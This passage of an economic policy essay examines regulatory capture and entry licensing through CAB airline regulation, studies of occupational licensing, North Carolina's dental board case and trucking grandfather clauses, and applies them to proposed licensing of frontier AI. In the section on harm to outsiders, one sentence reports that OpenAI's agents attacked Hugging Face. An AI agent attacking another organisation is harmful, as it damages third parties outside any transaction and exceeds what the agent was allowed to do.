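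If cleaner meat was worth more than it cost, the packers' victories on fees and can dates amount at most to weak capture, since the public was still better off with the law than without it. Their success in keeping dates off cans is the best-documented part of the capture charge, and it had little to do with keeping out competitors. Inspection also did not protect the big packers for long. Refrigerated trucks let smaller companies slaughter closer to the farms, and grocery stores began to buy from them directly. By 1929 the Chicago packers' share of inspected slaughter had fallen to 58%, slightly below its 1908 level.

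## Entry and fare records: the Civil Aeronautics Board, 1938 to 1978

Under the Civil Aeronautics Act of 1938, officials could turn away a competent new airline because the public did not need another one, a power the meat inspectors lacked. For the next 40 years, a scheduled airline generally needed a federal agency's permission to carry passengers between states. The agency, which became the Civil Aeronautics Board in 1940, also controlled fares. A few airlines that flew only within California or Texas did not need the Board's permission, and the Board did not control their fares, so economists could compare them with the fares it controlled on similar flights.

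### How the airlines came to want a law

American airlines began by carrying mail. In 1925 Congress let private operators fly it under contract, and Barnes's *The Economic Role of Air Transportation* credits those contracts with making passenger flights financially possible. Under the Air Mail Act of 1934, airlines had to bid against one another for mail routes. An airline that expected passenger traffic to grow might sensibly bid below the cost of carrying the mail, because the contract gave it a start on a route that could become profitable later. The contracts ran for only a year, according to Time's *Transport* (1938), so the winner had little security. Stigler cited airlines as an industry that quickly moved away from competitive bidding to avoid sharing a subsidy with more and more rivals.

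In 1936 the scheduled airlines all left a trade body that aircraft manufacturers dominated and founded the Air Transport Association under Edgar Gorrell, a former army officer. Time magazine listed coordinating schedules, credit and buying power among the association's purposes.

According to Levine's *Revisionism Revised?* (1981), the industry told Congress that new firms kept trying to enter a business in which hardly anyone could make money. It said they would fight over the existing passengers, use up money that could have extended the network, and ruin the companies that had pioneered air travel. Many businesses had failed in the Depression, so Congress found this easy to believe. Levine thinks a modern economist would see the newcomers as investors looking past the Depression to a promising technology. The traffic figures support him. By Barnes's count, airlines flew 173 million passenger-miles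 (one passenger carried one mile) in 1933 and 1,147 million in 1940.

Levine thinks it does not matter whether the airlines believed their own forecast or merely hoped for a cartel. That is reasonable if the question is why Congress acted, but it does not establish the airlines' motive.

The airlines also had opponents inside the government. According to the encyclopedia entry *Civil Aeronautics Act (1938)*, the Post Office and the Commerce Department did not want to lose their control over aviation. President Roosevelt wanted the Interstate Commerce Commission to regulate airlines, and agreed to a separate agency only in January 1938. He signed the act that June. The industry welcomed it warmly and had good reason to. Time reported that existing airlines would get permanent certificates and keep their mail contracts during good behavior.

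### What the act required

The *Civil Aeronautics Act* (1938) required the new agency to treat competition as desirable "to the extent necessary to assure the sound development" of air transportation. An airline needed a certificate of public convenience and necessity, the usual legal form of an economic entry license in American transport. The agency had to refuse a certificate unless it found that the applicant was "fit, willing, and able" to provide the service and that the public convenience and necessity required it.

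Existing airlines could get certificates for their routes without showing that the public needed their service. An airline only had to apply within 120 days of the act's passage and prove that it had flown continuously from mid-May 1938 until the certificate rules took effect. It then received a certificate unless its service had been inadequate and inefficient.

A certificate named the cities an airline could serve. The airline could not abandon a route or transfer its certificate to another company without the agency's approval. It had to publish its fares, charge exactly those fares, and normally give 30 days' notice of a change. The agency could reject fares. Airlines competing on the same route generally ended up charging the same fare, according to *Lower Airline Costs Per Passenger Are Possible In The United States*, a 1977 study by GAO, Congress's auditors.

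Congress did not allow certificates to limit an airline's right to add flights or change its aircraft as business developed, so an airline that could not cut its fare could still offer a newer plane or an extra departure.

Roosevelt reorganized the agency in 1940. The Board kept economic regulation, safety rulemaking and accident investigation, while a separate administration handled air traffic control and certification (Navasarkian, Law Library of Congress, 2022).

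### One application, step by step

A hypothetical company, Lakeshore Airways, wants to fly between Chicago and Denver in 1955. It has six good aircraft, experienced crews and enough money to operate for two years. It proposes a fare one-third below the existing one.

Lakeshore files its application, and the Board posts a notice. Anyone with an interest can object, and the two airlines already on the route do. A third established airline then applies for the same route. If the route can support only one more airline, the Board has to hear the two applications together. The courts took this rule from a broadcasting case in which two stations could not physically share a frequency. The Second Circuit described in *Eastern Air Lines v. Civil Aeronautics Board* (1959) how courts had extended it to air routes that excluded each other "as a matter of economic fact".

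At the hearing, Lakeshore proves that it is fit, willing and able, so the dispute is over need. The two incumbents show that they offer 1,000 seats a day and sell 550. They estimate that Lakeshore would take 100 of those passengers, leaving their planes 45% full instead of 55%. Lakeshore replies that its lower fare would attract people who now take the train or stay at home, but it can only predict those passengers, while the incumbents can point to seats that are already empty.

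The Board can now refuse Lakeshore without finding anything wrong with the airline. It can decide that the route already has enough seats, or that the public needs another airline and the established applicant should be the one to fly it.

Senator Pat McCarran, who managed the bill in the Senate in 1938, had illustrated this procedure with a route from Chicago to Salt Lake City, in a speech that Levine quotes. The agency would admit a second airline if traffic could support one. Otherwise it would say, "No, you cannot go in; you cannot set up another line". McCarran argued that if a second airline entered anyway, both would fail and leave the public with no service.

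A real applicant might also have waited years for an answer. In 1951 the Board opened a proceeding with some 66 applicants on the large irregular carriers, airlines that had grown up flying without regular schedules or certificates. Two examiners had taken testimony on about half of the applicants when the Board put off further hearings. Established airlines objected in court that the Board had let the irregular carriers operate under an exemption (*American Airlines v. Civil Aeronautics Board*, D.C. Circuit, 1956).

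### Who got in and who did not

In 1971 Stigler observed that the Board had not allowed "a single new trunk line to be launched" since 1938. This remained true until deregulation. The Heritage Foundation's *Airline Deregulation* reports that the Board received 79 applications to start a trunk airline after 1950 and granted none.

Mergers meanwhile reduced the number of trunk airlines from 16 in 1938 to ten by the 1970s, according to a passage from Thomas McCraw's *Prophets of Regulation* that the Technology Liberation Front reproduces. GAO counts 11 in 1974, probably because it includes Pan American, which had flown mainly abroad. On GAO's figures, the trunk airlines' domestic traffic grew about 280 times, from 430 million passenger-miles in 1939 to 121 billion in 1974, while the number of companies fell by about a third.

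Critics sometimes shorten this record to the claim that no new airline entered for 40 years, which is wrong. The Heritage Foundation counts 86 new airlines of other kinds since 1938. The number of airlines with certificates rose from 22 in 1946 to 48 in 1950, then fell to 33 by 1973. Most of the entrants belonged to a few groups:

- **Local service airlines.** In July 1944 the Board announced what it called an "experiment" in serving smaller and more isolated towns, as the economist George Eads recounts. It expected little traffic there. Eight of these airlines remained in 1974.
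- **Charter airlines.** The irregular carriers survived on exemptions for years. In 1961 they were still asking for something more secure, and the House Committee on Interstate and Foreign Commerce's *Limited Air Carrier Certificates* (1961) records hearings on three bills that would have let the Board give them limited certificates.
- **Freight airlines.** The passenger airlines and their trade association opposed all their applications after the Second World War. The Board let the surviving freight airlines operate temporarily in May 1947, but it took more than three years to decide on their certificates.
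- **Commuter airlines.** These flew small aircraft, mostly to small towns, under an exemption from the certificate requirement.

The Board thus admitted newcomers mainly where they threatened the trunk airlines least. GAO found that the trunks still carried nearly 90% of domestic passenger traffic between 1969 and 1974. But the Board also exempted the irregular carriers over the trunk airlines' objections, and then had to defend that decision in court.

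The trunk airlines also had to compete with one another. In an early example, the Civil Aeronautics Authority let Northwest Airlines fly from the Twin Cities to Duluth but denied other routes, according to its *Civil Aeronautics Journal* (1940). By the 1970s the Board had authorized two or more airlines on most major interstate routes.

This makes it harder to say whether the Board followed its instructions. McCarran had said that the agency would admit another airline if there was enough traffic, and traffic grew enormously. The Board's defenders could answer that the Board did admit another airline to most busy routes, and that McCarran never said the airline had to be a new company. Still, if 79 applicants wanted to start a trunk airline in an industry growing this fast, it is hard to believe that the public had no use for any of them.

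### Fares outside the Board's reach

Entry figures do not measure what the policy cost passengers, so economists turned to California. Pacific Southwest Airlines (PSA) flew large aircraft between Los Angeles, San Francisco and San Diego, and the Board had no authority over it because it never left the state. Michael Levine compared PSA's fares with Board-regulated fares in a 1965 *Yale Law Journal* article, and William Jordan extended the comparison in a 1970 book.

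In a later essay, *Does Airline Regulation Benefit the Consumer?*, Levine reported that a passenger could fly from Los Angeles to San Francisco for $22.50 and compared this with the fare the Board had set for the same flight.

Jordan compared fares within California with fares in the Northeast Corridor, which includes Boston, New York and Washington. He concluded that interstate fares in 1965 would have been 32 to 47% lower without the Board, according to Reason's *Trends* (1973).

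California might simply have been a cheap place to fly. Its main routes were among the busiest in the country, which made it easier to fill planes, and it gets less snow than Boston. PSA flew short distances, carried little cargo and did not offer first class. The trunk airlines' passengers often changed planes, so the airlines had to transfer their bags. PSA had also survived a period in which many small California airlines failed, so comparing the trunk airlines with PSA means comparing them with one of the better-run companies.

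Jordan (1975), in *CAB Regulation and Airline Efficiency*, compared the trunk airlines with the intrastate airlines on busy California routes. Both flew between the same cities and had access to the same passengers, but the trunks filled fewer of their seats. The intrastate airlines matched their schedules more closely to the times when people wanted to fly. From 1954 to 1965 they filled an average of 71% of their seats, while the trunks filled 59% of their coach seats. The trunk figure covers all their coach routes, not just those in California, so the comparison is imperfect, but Jordan also compared schedules on the California routes themselves.

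In 1972, Theodore Keeler estimated what fares would be with less regulation, without assuming that the rest of the country was like California. He modeled what it would cost the trunk airlines to fly a given route if their planes were 60% full, had only coach seats and flew the distances that suited them best. He then added a normal return on investment to get the fare that would cover the total. On 30 busy routes in 1969, actual fares were 20 to 95% higher than his estimates.

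A Senate subcommittee asked GAO to check Keeler's results. GAO reproduced them, replaced the weaker parts of his cost model with the Board's own, added first-class service back in, and extended the estimates to the trunk airlines' whole domestic system. It found that passengers could have saved $1.4 billion to $1.8 billion a year between 1969 and 1974. For all three studies, the table shows how much lower fares could have been, converting the results where a study instead reported how much too high fares were.

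| Comparison | How much lower fares would have been |
|---|---|
| Northeast Corridor against California, 1965 (Jordan) | 32–47% |
| 30 busy routes, 1969 (Keeler) | 17–49% |
| All domestic trunk routes, 1969–74 (GAO) | 18–33% |

The studies are not independent, since Keeler and GAO both used PSA as a guide to how an unregulated airline would behave. GAO also tested its assumptions and found that its estimate depended heavily on the number of seats per plane. With the airlines' actual seating, the estimated saving fell to as little as $500 million in one of the years. Passengers were therefore paying partly for legroom, which some of them wanted. But GAO also thought the Board's cost model overstated the cost of short flights, and that correcting it could raise the savings to between $1.8 billion and $2.5 billion a year.

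The Board very likely kept fares well above what many passengers would have chosen to pay. The exact percentage is much less certain, especially for lightly traveled routes, on which California provides little evidence.

### Why high fares did not make the airlines rich

The airlines were not very profitable, despite high prices, fast growth and no new rivals. In 1974, their best year since 1967, the trunk airlines earned 3.3% on revenue, according to the Aerospace Industries Association, while bus companies earned 6.5%. The next year the major airlines lost about $100 million.

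The explanation is that the Board controlled fares but not flights. A plane breaks even when the share of seats it fills is

L = C / (pS),

where C is the cost of the flight, p is the fare and S is the number of seats. A higher fare lowers L, so the airline can afford to fly with more empty seats.

Suppose that a flight costs $3,000 and the plane has 100 seats. At a fare of $50, it needs 60 passengers to break even. At $75 it needs only 40. If 1,200 people a day want to fly the route, the airlines can break even with 20 flights a day at the lower fare and 30 at the higher one. At $75 with 20 flights, they would make $30,000 a day between them. But each airline can win passengers from the others by adding a departure, and as long as the planes are more than 40% full, another flight still looks worthwhile. By the time there are 30 flights, the whole $30,000 has gone on fuel, crews and aircraft.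 (For simplicity, this ignores the people who would stop flying at $75.)

All the airlines would have been better off if they had agreed to fly less. The Board approved some agreements to cut flights in the early 1970s, but Jordan says it had been slow to do so.

The economists George Douglas and James Miller studied this competition in a 1974 book. Citing them, Levine writes that business travelers may have gained from it, because they wanted frequent flights and a seat at short notice. Occasional travelers, who might have preferred a cheaper ticket, helped pay for that service.

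Jordan roughly estimated that the airlines wasted $315 million a year on aircraft alone. Their flight equipment had cost $12.25 billion. If they had filled 25% more of their seats, they could have carried the same passengers with 80% of the fleet, costing $9.8 billion. Without the pressure to own the latest model, they could also have kept each plane for 17.5 years instead of 14. Replacing the fleet would then have cost $560 million a year ($9.8 billion / 17.5) instead of $875 million ($12.25 billion / 14).

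Employees got some of the money too. A union could ask for higher pay without worrying that a cheaper airline would enter and take the work, and the airlines could pass on the cost by agreeing on higher fares through the Board. In 1975 airline workers earned $7.22 an hour, 59% above the average for private nonfarm workers, according to Crandall (1986), *Economic Rents as a Barrier to Deregulation*. By 1984, six years after deregulation, the gap had narrowed to 39%. The skills of pilots and mechanics must account for some of the gap, but it is harder to explain the narrowing that way.

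Low profits are therefore poor evidence that regulation did not protect an industry. They are also a problem for Stigler's account, which treats shareholders as the buyers of regulation, because shareholders seem to have kept very little of the extra money that passengers paid under it.

### Deregulation over the airlines' objections

In early 1975 Senator Edward Kennedy held hearings on the Board, recorded in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of Civil Aeronautics Board practices and procedures* (1975). Witnesses could point to California and, by then, Texas, where Southwest Airlines had begun flying between the main cities. Ending youth discounts had already made the Board unpopular with many students and their parents, and the airlines could no longer count on the public's inattention.

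The Board began to change as well. Its new chairman, John Robson, proposed that spring to experiment with letting airlines start and stop service more freely, and a committee the Board had set up to review its rules recommended deregulation. That October the Ford administration sent Congress a bill. According to the Heritage Foundation's summary, it would have let airlines raise fares by up to 10% a year without the Board intervening, and cut them by up to 20% in the first year and 40% in the second. After that, they could have cut fares to any level that covered their operating costs.

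Almost the whole industry opposed deregulation. McCraw writes that none of the trunk airlines wanted it, and eight local service airlines filed comments against the Ford bill. A member of Congress from Hawaii feared that large airlines would cut fares until the small ones failed and then raise them again. United, the largest airline, changed sides before the end, so Levine's description of the opposition as unanimous is slightly too strong. The industry lost despite being well organized and well funded. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 phased out control of entry and fares by 1983 and abolished the Board from 1985. In its new statement of policy, Congress listed "low-price services" among the things the Board had to consider.

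The Board had helped to bring this about. Alfred Kahn, an economist who became chairman in 1977, argued for abolishing the agency, and Levine says that its career staff, skeptical at first, came to agree. An agency that served the airlines, or that mainly wanted to preserve its own power, would be expected to fight to keep the system. Levine calls the episode "flatly inconsistent" with the capture theory and with Stigler's. He had a stake because he had worked for Kahn at the Board, but he was also giving up a view he had once tried to defend.

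Levine's alternative explanation is that Congress made an honest mistake in 1938 and corrected it once economists had shown its costs. The legislative record partly supports this. McCarran denied that the bill would freeze the industry or create monopolies, though in the same speech he said he wanted to give the pioneers the best of "the break". Carpenter and Moss were probably right that the industry's intent is hard to prove.

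Other explanations keep more of the capture theory. Crandall argues that Congress can deregulate when there are few rents left to take away, and that the airlines' shareholders had almost none by 1978. Peltzman's explanation is similar. The airlines fought hard for a system that earned them so little because they had bought fleets and signed wage agreements that made sense only at the Board's fares. Even an airline with ordinary profits could expect to lose money if fares fell.

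Capture may also be less permanent than the theory assumed. Presidents choose a board's members, and a new chairman can change what it does within a year or two. Levine anticipates this objection and replies that the theories were supposed to hold no matter who ran the agency. That is a good reply to Stigler, who thought industries would get the regulators they wanted, but it is weaker against the narrower claim that the airlines had captured the Board in, say, 1955. The events of 1978 show that an industry can lose control of its regulator, or may never have had full control, but they do not explain away the 79 applications.

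Some members of Congress opposed reform because they saw nothing wrong with the existing airlines. Passengers could see the frequent flights and roomy cabins, but nobody could identify the people who would have flown at a lower fare. Levine thinks the examples of California and Texas were probably indispensable in persuading these skeptics. If the 1938 act had also covered flights within a state, reformers would have had to rely on economists' estimates of what an unregulated airline might charge.

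## Statistical comparisons: licensed occupations

Economists can compare licensed occupations across all fifty states, whereas they could compare the Board's fares with those of only a couple of states. The states do most occupational licensing, started at different dates, and still differ in which jobs they license. *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States* (Kleiner and Soltas, 2022) gives the example of dental assistants, who need a license in Minnesota but not in Wisconsin. About one in five employed American adults of working age holds a license.

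These licenses also resemble the AI proposals more closely than an airline's certificate did, because they generally require passing a test of competence. Occupations can therefore show whether such a test keeps people out even when nobody limits how many can be licensed.

### Stigler's regressions

Stigler used occupations as a second test of his theory. For each one, he tried to explain the year in which a state first regulated entry:

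year of first regulation = a + b(share of the labor force) + c(share in large cities)

The first share is the occupation's fraction of the state's labor force. The second is the fraction of its members who lived in cities of more than 100,000 people, or 50,000 in the earliest data. A large occupation has more votes, and one concentrated in a few cities is easier to organize. Stigler therefore expected b and c to be negative, meaning that larger shares go with earlier regulation.

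When he pooled the occupations, the coefficient on size (b) was −0.450, with a t-statistic of 0.59, and the coefficient on urban concentration (c) was −12.133, with a t-statistic of 4.00. The t-statistic compares an estimate with its margin of error, and economists usually want at least 2, so only urban concentration had a detectable effect. If large cities held an extra quarter of a state's barbers, the estimate implies that the state would have regulated barbers about three years sooner.

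Stigler himself called his results "not robust". In the regressions for single occupations, more than half of the coefficients were insignificant, and many of those had the wrong sign. His data were also crude. He measured the number and location of barbers in 1930, although 14 states had begun licensing them by 1910.

The urban result would have been ambiguous even with better data. Unlike villagers, who know which doctor to avoid, people in a city often have to choose among strangers. A legislature that cared only about patients might therefore have acted sooner in a state with large cities.

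Stigler's comparison of licensed and unlicensed occupations has the same problem. Members of licensed occupations were less likely to work for businesses, which he attributed to employers having a reason to fight licensing. But an engineering firm can also judge an engineer much better than a patient can judge a surgeon, so its engineers have less need of a license. Stigler also found that states with more livestock per rural resident licensed veterinarians later. He took this as a sign that farmers had organized against licensing, but farmers who hire a vet every month may also be good at judging whether one is competent.

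### How a license can raise quality

The rival explanation starts from George Akerlof's 1970 result that bad products can drive out good ones when buyers cannot tell them apart. Hayne Leland applied the idea to licensing in 1979.

Suppose customers would pay $100 for a repair by a trained electrician and $40 for one by an untrained electrician. Half of electricians are trained, but customers cannot tell which, so they will pay at most the average, $70. Trained electricians need $80 a job to cover the cost of training, so they leave the trade. Customers soon learn that only untrained electricians remain and will then pay no more than $40. If an untrained electrician's costs are $30 a job, each repair is worth $10 more to the customer than it costs to provide.

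Now the state requires training. Customers will pay up to $100 for a repair that costs $80, so the net benefit is $20 per repair. The license has doubled the net benefit, although the price has at least doubled too and fewer people may do the work.

But if customers valued the trained electrician's work at only $85, the net benefit would fall to $5. The price would still rise, some electricians would have to leave, and those who stayed might well support the law. *Specialization and Regulation* (Law and Kim, 2004) points out that most of the evidence economists cite for capture is of this kind. Both theories predict higher earnings, fewer practitioners and a trade that lobbies for its own license. They differ over quality, which should improve if the license solves the buyer's problem and stay the same or get worse if it only protects the trade.

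### Doctors and midwives before 1940

Law and Kim studied eleven occupations between 1880 and 1930, when states passed many of the first licensing laws. They estimated how the odds that a state would license an occupation changed with the occupation's size and the urban share of the state's population. In their pooled estimate, a ten-percentage-point increase in the urban share raised the odds by about 16%. The occupation's size also mattered, unlike in Stigler's pooled result.

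Law and Kim favor the public interest explanation, partly because of which occupations grew more slowly under licensing. Licensing slowed entry into only four of the eleven: physicians, dentists, veterinarians and architects. The first three sell directly to the public, and their mistakes can be catastrophic. Barbers' mistakes do less harm, and licensing did not slow the growth in their numbers. Law and Kim acknowledge that architects do not fit the pattern.

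The results for physicians and dentists also depend on the method, appearing only when Law and Kim use the number of other occupations a state had licensed to predict whether it licensed the profession being studied. This method is meant to account for large occupations getting licensed sooner, but a state that licenses many trades may differ in other ways that affect how fast a profession grows.

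For medicine, Law and Kim could look at quality directly. They counted how many of seven requirements each state imposed, such as an exam or a four-year medical degree, and compared the count with death rates from 1900 to 1930. Each additional requirement was associated with about eight fewer infant deaths per 1,000 children under one, one fewer maternal death per 1,000 live births, and two fewer deaths from appendicitis per 100,000 people. There was no detectable association with deaths from cancer, which even the best doctors of the time could not prevent. Physicians did not earn detectably more in the stricter states between 1929 and 1932.

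This may not be good evidence for the quality theory, because surgery was improving throughout the country while the states were tightening their rules. Law and Kim list no control for a national trend in their analysis of death rates, so the apparent effect of licensing may be due to antiseptics. Stricter states also had more malpractice cases in their appeals courts. Law and Kim plausibly suggest that licensing gave patients a clearer standard to hold doctors to, but more cases would be a surprising result if the main effect of licensing was better doctors.

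The evidence on midwives is stronger. *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson, Brown and colleagues, 2020) uses differences in the timing and details of the midwifery laws that states and cities introduced between 1900 and 1940. It finds that requiring midwives to be licensed reduced maternal mortality by 7 to 8%. If 700 mothers were dying per 100,000 births, that would mean about 50 fewer deaths. Licensing may also have slightly reduced infant mortality. Anderson and colleagues call their estimates the strongest evidence to date that licensing can improve consumers' health.

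Whether a license restricts a trade depends partly on what the law allowed before. Licensing midwives can give families more choice where midwives previously had no legal way to practice. Kiser (2024) examined American births from 1989 to 2021 and found that home births rose by 20 to 30% when states began to license midwives who were not nurses. She found little evidence that the health of mothers or infants changed.

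### Who got the laws passed

*The Origins and Evolution of Occupational Licensing in the United States* (Carollo, Hicks and colleagues, 2025, revised June 2026) is a much larger successor to Stigler's test. It records when states began to regulate more than 250 occupations between 1870 and 2020, and estimates that licensing laws covered about 6% of American workers in 1950 and cover more than 20% today.

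For laws passed before 1940, Carollo and colleagues find the reverse of Stigler's pooled result. The number of people in an occupation strongly predicts early regulation, while a larger urban population goes with slightly later regulation. The measures differ, since Stigler used the share of an occupation's members who lived in large cities and Carollo and colleagues use the share of the state's population that was urban. Even so, Stigler's one clearly significant result now looks fragile. The new result on size doesn't prove that larger occupations were regulated earlier because they had more votes. A licensing board costs money to run however few people it licenses, so a state may have waited until an occupation was large enough to justify one.

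Carollo and colleagues also used descriptions of each job's tasks to estimate how serious mistakes on the job could be and how hard the work was to learn. An occupation one standard deviation above average on either measure was about seven percentage points more likely to be regulated in a given state in 2020, as the public interest theory predicts. But every state licenses barbers and cosmetologists, whose work scores below average on both measures.

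The trades' own interests mattered too. In the decades of mass immigration before 1940, states were more likely to regulate an occupation when its native-born workers faced more competition from new arrivals. Because licensing can keep immigrants out, Carollo and colleagues predicted how many would enter each job from where earlier immigrants from the same countries had settled and what work they did in other states, rather than using the actual number. One extra predicted immigrant per native-born worker over five years, an enormous inflow, raised the probability of regulation by about 11%. Some of the laws openly restricted this competition by requiring practitioners to be US citizens.

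Professional associations seem to have helped a great deal in getting occupations licensed. For nine major occupations, including nurses, accountants and pharmacists, the probability that a state regulated the occupation rose by more than 20 percentage points within five years of the founding of a state professional association. The probability was not trending upward just before the founding, which makes it less likely that the profession's growth explains both events. Civil engineers were an exception. Their national society at first opposed licensing, and the founding of their state associations had no visible effect.

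An association would lobby for the same law whether it wanted to get rid of quacks or competitors. In a possibly apocryphal story that the Council of State Governments published in 1952, a governor asks the representatives of a trade whether they want a license to protect the public or to create a monopoly, and their spokesman says, "we're interested in a little of each." Law and Kim retell the story, as do Carollo and colleagues.

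More than half of the laws that only protected a job title or made practitioners register eventually became licensing requirements. States permanently repealed fewer than 5% of the policies in the data, and some of those repeals, such as the ones for horseshoers and watchmakers, came after the job had almost disappeared.

### What licensing does to a trade today

To estimate the effects of current licenses, Kleiner and Soltas used the national Current Population Survey, which has asked workers about licenses since 2015. They looked for occupations whose workers were unusually likely to be licensed in a given state, compared with the same occupation in other states and with other occupations in that state. They estimate that licensing all of an occupation's workers, rather than none, raises wages by 15% and hours per worker by 3%, and reduces its employment by 29%.

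In an occupation with 100 workers who each work 40 hours a week at $20 an hour, customers spend $80,000 a week. On these estimates, licensing would leave 71 workers, each working about 41.2 hours a week at $23 an hour. Customers would spend about $67,300 a week, 16% less.

Kleiner and Soltas use the fall in spending to judge whether customers are better off. In their model, customers spend more on a trade if its quality rises by enough to justify the higher price, and less if it does not. Customers value licensed work more highly, but this makes up for only 80% of the price increase. Similarly, the fall in employment shows whether workers are better off. Licensing would not deter people from entering the occupation if the higher wage fully made up for the cost of training, but it makes up for only about 60%. Overall, they estimate that licensing destroys about 12% of the value that workers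 and customers get from the occupation, with workers bearing 70% of the loss. Those already in the trade may still support the law, since they can often avoid the new training requirement.

These figures apply only to jobs that some states license and others do not. Every state licenses doctors, so the method cannot compare licensed doctors with unlicensed ones. Kleiner and Soltas found that customers valued licensing more in occupations licensed by more states. They extended that pattern to occupations licensed in every state and concluded that licensing those occupations probably does more good than harm.

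*Consumer Protection in an Online World* (Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues, 2020) examined more than a million requests that individual customers posted on an online marketplace for work such as painting and home renovation. Professionals could send the platform proof of a license, and a badge appeared on their profiles once the platform had checked it, typically about six days later. The study compared bids made just before and just after the badge appeared, to separate the effect of the badge from other differences between professionals with and without licenses. The badge made no significant difference to a professional's chance of being hired, but a first customer review raised it. In a separate survey, fewer than 1% of customers put licensing among their top three reasons for choosing someone.

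Customers may ignore the badge because they assume everyone has a license, so this finding does not show that licensing is useless. The comparison of states is stronger evidence against licensing. Where the rules were stricter, fewer professionals bid for each job and prices were higher, but customers were no more satisfied and no more likely to use the platform again. Farronato and colleagues reached the same conclusion in the version they published in 2024. In *Does Occupational Licensing Reduce Value Creation on Digital Platforms?*, Blair and Fisher used 21 million observations from a home services marketplace and found that licensing made professionals less likely to accept the customers the platform sent them.

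A customer may give a good rating without knowing that the wiring behind the wall is dangerous. Farronato and colleagues acknowledge that ratings miss such hidden dangers, as well as harm to other people and very rare mistakes with severe consequences. The midwifery study could detect a benefit because deaths in childbirth were common and officials counted them.

### Boards staffed by the trade

Most states leave licensing to a board, and members of the licensed occupation usually hold most of its seats. Six of the eight members of North Carolina's dental board were practicing dentists elected by other dentists. The state's dentists began to offer teeth whitening in the 1990s. By 2003 non-dentists were offering it for less, and dentists complained to the board, mostly about the low prices and seldom about danger to customers. Although the state's dental law did not mention whitening, the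 board began sending letters in 2006 that told the non-dentists and their suppliers to stop. It sent at least 47, and the non-dentists left the market.

The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces antitrust law, brought a case against the board. The board argued that antitrust law did not apply to it because it was a state agency. In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against the board. It held that a board controlled by people active in the occupation it regulates is immune from antitrust law only if the state actively supervises it, and no state official had reviewed the letters.

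This case comes closer to meeting Carpenter and Moss's standard of proof than the airline case does. Most of the dentists on the board in those years earned money from whitening, the complaints show what worried the profession, and the letters had an immediate effect. The Commission also found plenty of evidence that the cheaper service was safe. But the case is about how the board used its power many years after the state created it, so it doesn't show why North Carolina began to license dentists.

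Justice Samuel Alito wrote in dissent that states had staffed medical and dental boards with practitioners from the beginning, because practitioners understand the work. He also argued that an agency can be captured in many ways even without active competitors among its members. The ruling covers state boards, so it would not bind a federal AI agency. But Alito's second point applies well to such an agency, which could bar current employees of AI companies from its staff and still depend on people who used to work for them or hope to do so later.

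### From millions of workers to a few companies

The occupational studies show that a test of competence can shrink a trade considerably even without a quota. This weakens the argument that an AI license would not harm competition because it would resemble a driving test. But the 29% fall in employment is a poor guide to how many AI developers a license would exclude, because every new electrician must spend years in training, while an audit, as Erickson argued, is a serious obstacle mainly for small companies.

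The number of competitors matters too. A city that loses 29% of its electricians still has plenty competing on price. But if a license kept just one capable developer out of a market with five leading companies, customers might notice.

Lobbying should be easier for a few companies than for thousands of nurses, who needed an association before they could press for a law. But AI companies often want different things from a license, while nurses in the same state want much the same thing. Stigler observed that occupations with a national market, such as scientists and college teachers, mostly had no license or only a partial one, because employers could recruit in another state if one state's license raised salaries. AI companies also sell nationally, which may be one reason the argument is over a federal license.

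The estimates of harm to the public are the hardest to apply to AI. Kleiner and Soltas assume that nobody outside the transaction gets hurt, though they note that this may be wrong in construction, where a falling beam can hit a passerby. Harm to outsiders is a large part of the case for licensing frontier AI. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and the attack did not depend on Hugging Face having bought anything from OpenAI. A method that measures the value of a license by what customers will pay would not count the benefit of preventing such an attack.

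## Grandfather clauses and exemptions for incumbents

People already in a trade often support a costly new requirement because they won't have to meet it. An exemption can win over a company for the same reason. In the earlier example of raising rivals' costs, a rule that cost the incumbent $20 million a year was worth supporting only if it had more than a 10% chance of deterring a competitor. If an exemption cuts that cost to $2 million, the rule is worth supporting if that chance is above 1%.

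### Four ways to spare an incumbent

An automatic license lets existing operators continue without passing the new test, as it did for the airlines in 1938. Newcomers may never get a license if the test requires showing a need for more service. If the test is competence, they can get one, but only they have to pay for the training.

A law can instead exempt existing products. An incumbent then has to comply only for new products, while a newcomer has to comply for everything it sells. The exemption is worth most in industries where products last a long time.

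A longer transition period is worth less to incumbents than a permanent exemption. If compliance costs $10 million a year and incumbents get two extra years to comply, each saves $20 million that a newcomer has to spend. After that, they all pay the same.

A standard modeled on what incumbents already do is the hardest protection for incumbents to spot in a law, because the law contains no exemption. Incumbents comply by carrying on as before, while a newcomer with a different method has to rebuild or prove that its method is as good. The butchers who wanted inspectors to see every animal alive were asking for such a standard, since they slaughtered locally and the Chicago packers did not.

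There are good arguments for exempting incumbents. A barber who has cut hair lawfully for thirty years did nothing wrong by not attending a school that the state has only now made compulsory. Exemptions also keep services running. If every trucker needed a hearing before his next delivery, shops would run out of food well before officials finished the hearings. Finally, the people with the most to lose from a law can often block it, so exempting them may be the only way to pass it.

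But these arguments usually justify less than incumbents get. A temporary license, valid until officials have examined the holder, would keep the trucks running. Fairness to an aging barber doesn't justify letting a company sell the same product forever. The political argument is harder to limit, because incumbents may oppose the law unless it gives them a permanent advantage. The legislature then has to decide whether the law is still worth passing. It may not be if existing products cause most of the harm, especially if the cost of approving new products keeps the old ones on sale longer.

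### Trucking after 1935

The federal government had no direct control over who could start a railroad until Congress gave the Interstate Commerce Commission power over new lines in 1920, as *Entry Control in Surface Transport* recounts. The Motor Carrier Act of 1935 extended the system to trucks. A company that wanted to carry goods between states for the general public then needed a certificate of public convenience and necessity.

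Existing truckers did not have to show that the public needed them. According to the court in *Elliott Bros. Trucking Co. v. United States*, the Commission had to issue a certificate if the applicant, or the business it had taken over, was genuinely operating on June 1, 1935. The act did not become law until August, so nobody could qualify by starting a trucking company after it passed.

The courts read the clause narrowly. In the Gregg Cartage case, the US Supreme Court (1942) held that a carrier must have operated continuously from that date until the Commission's hearing, apart from interruptions beyond its control. Bankruptcy did not qualify as such an interruption, whatever its cause. A certificate also generally covered only the routes and goods that the carrier could prove it had served, so an established company might have to show need, like any newcomer, before serving another city.

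*Grove v. United States* explains why the Commission set a deadline for grandfather claims. The Commission could not judge whether the public needed another carrier until it knew how many already had a right to operate. Existing carriers therefore had an advantage beyond their automatic certificates, because officials also counted them as evidence that a route had enough trucks. The deadline gave newcomers some protection. Without it, an older carrier might have claimed the same traffic after a new company had proved need and won a certificate.

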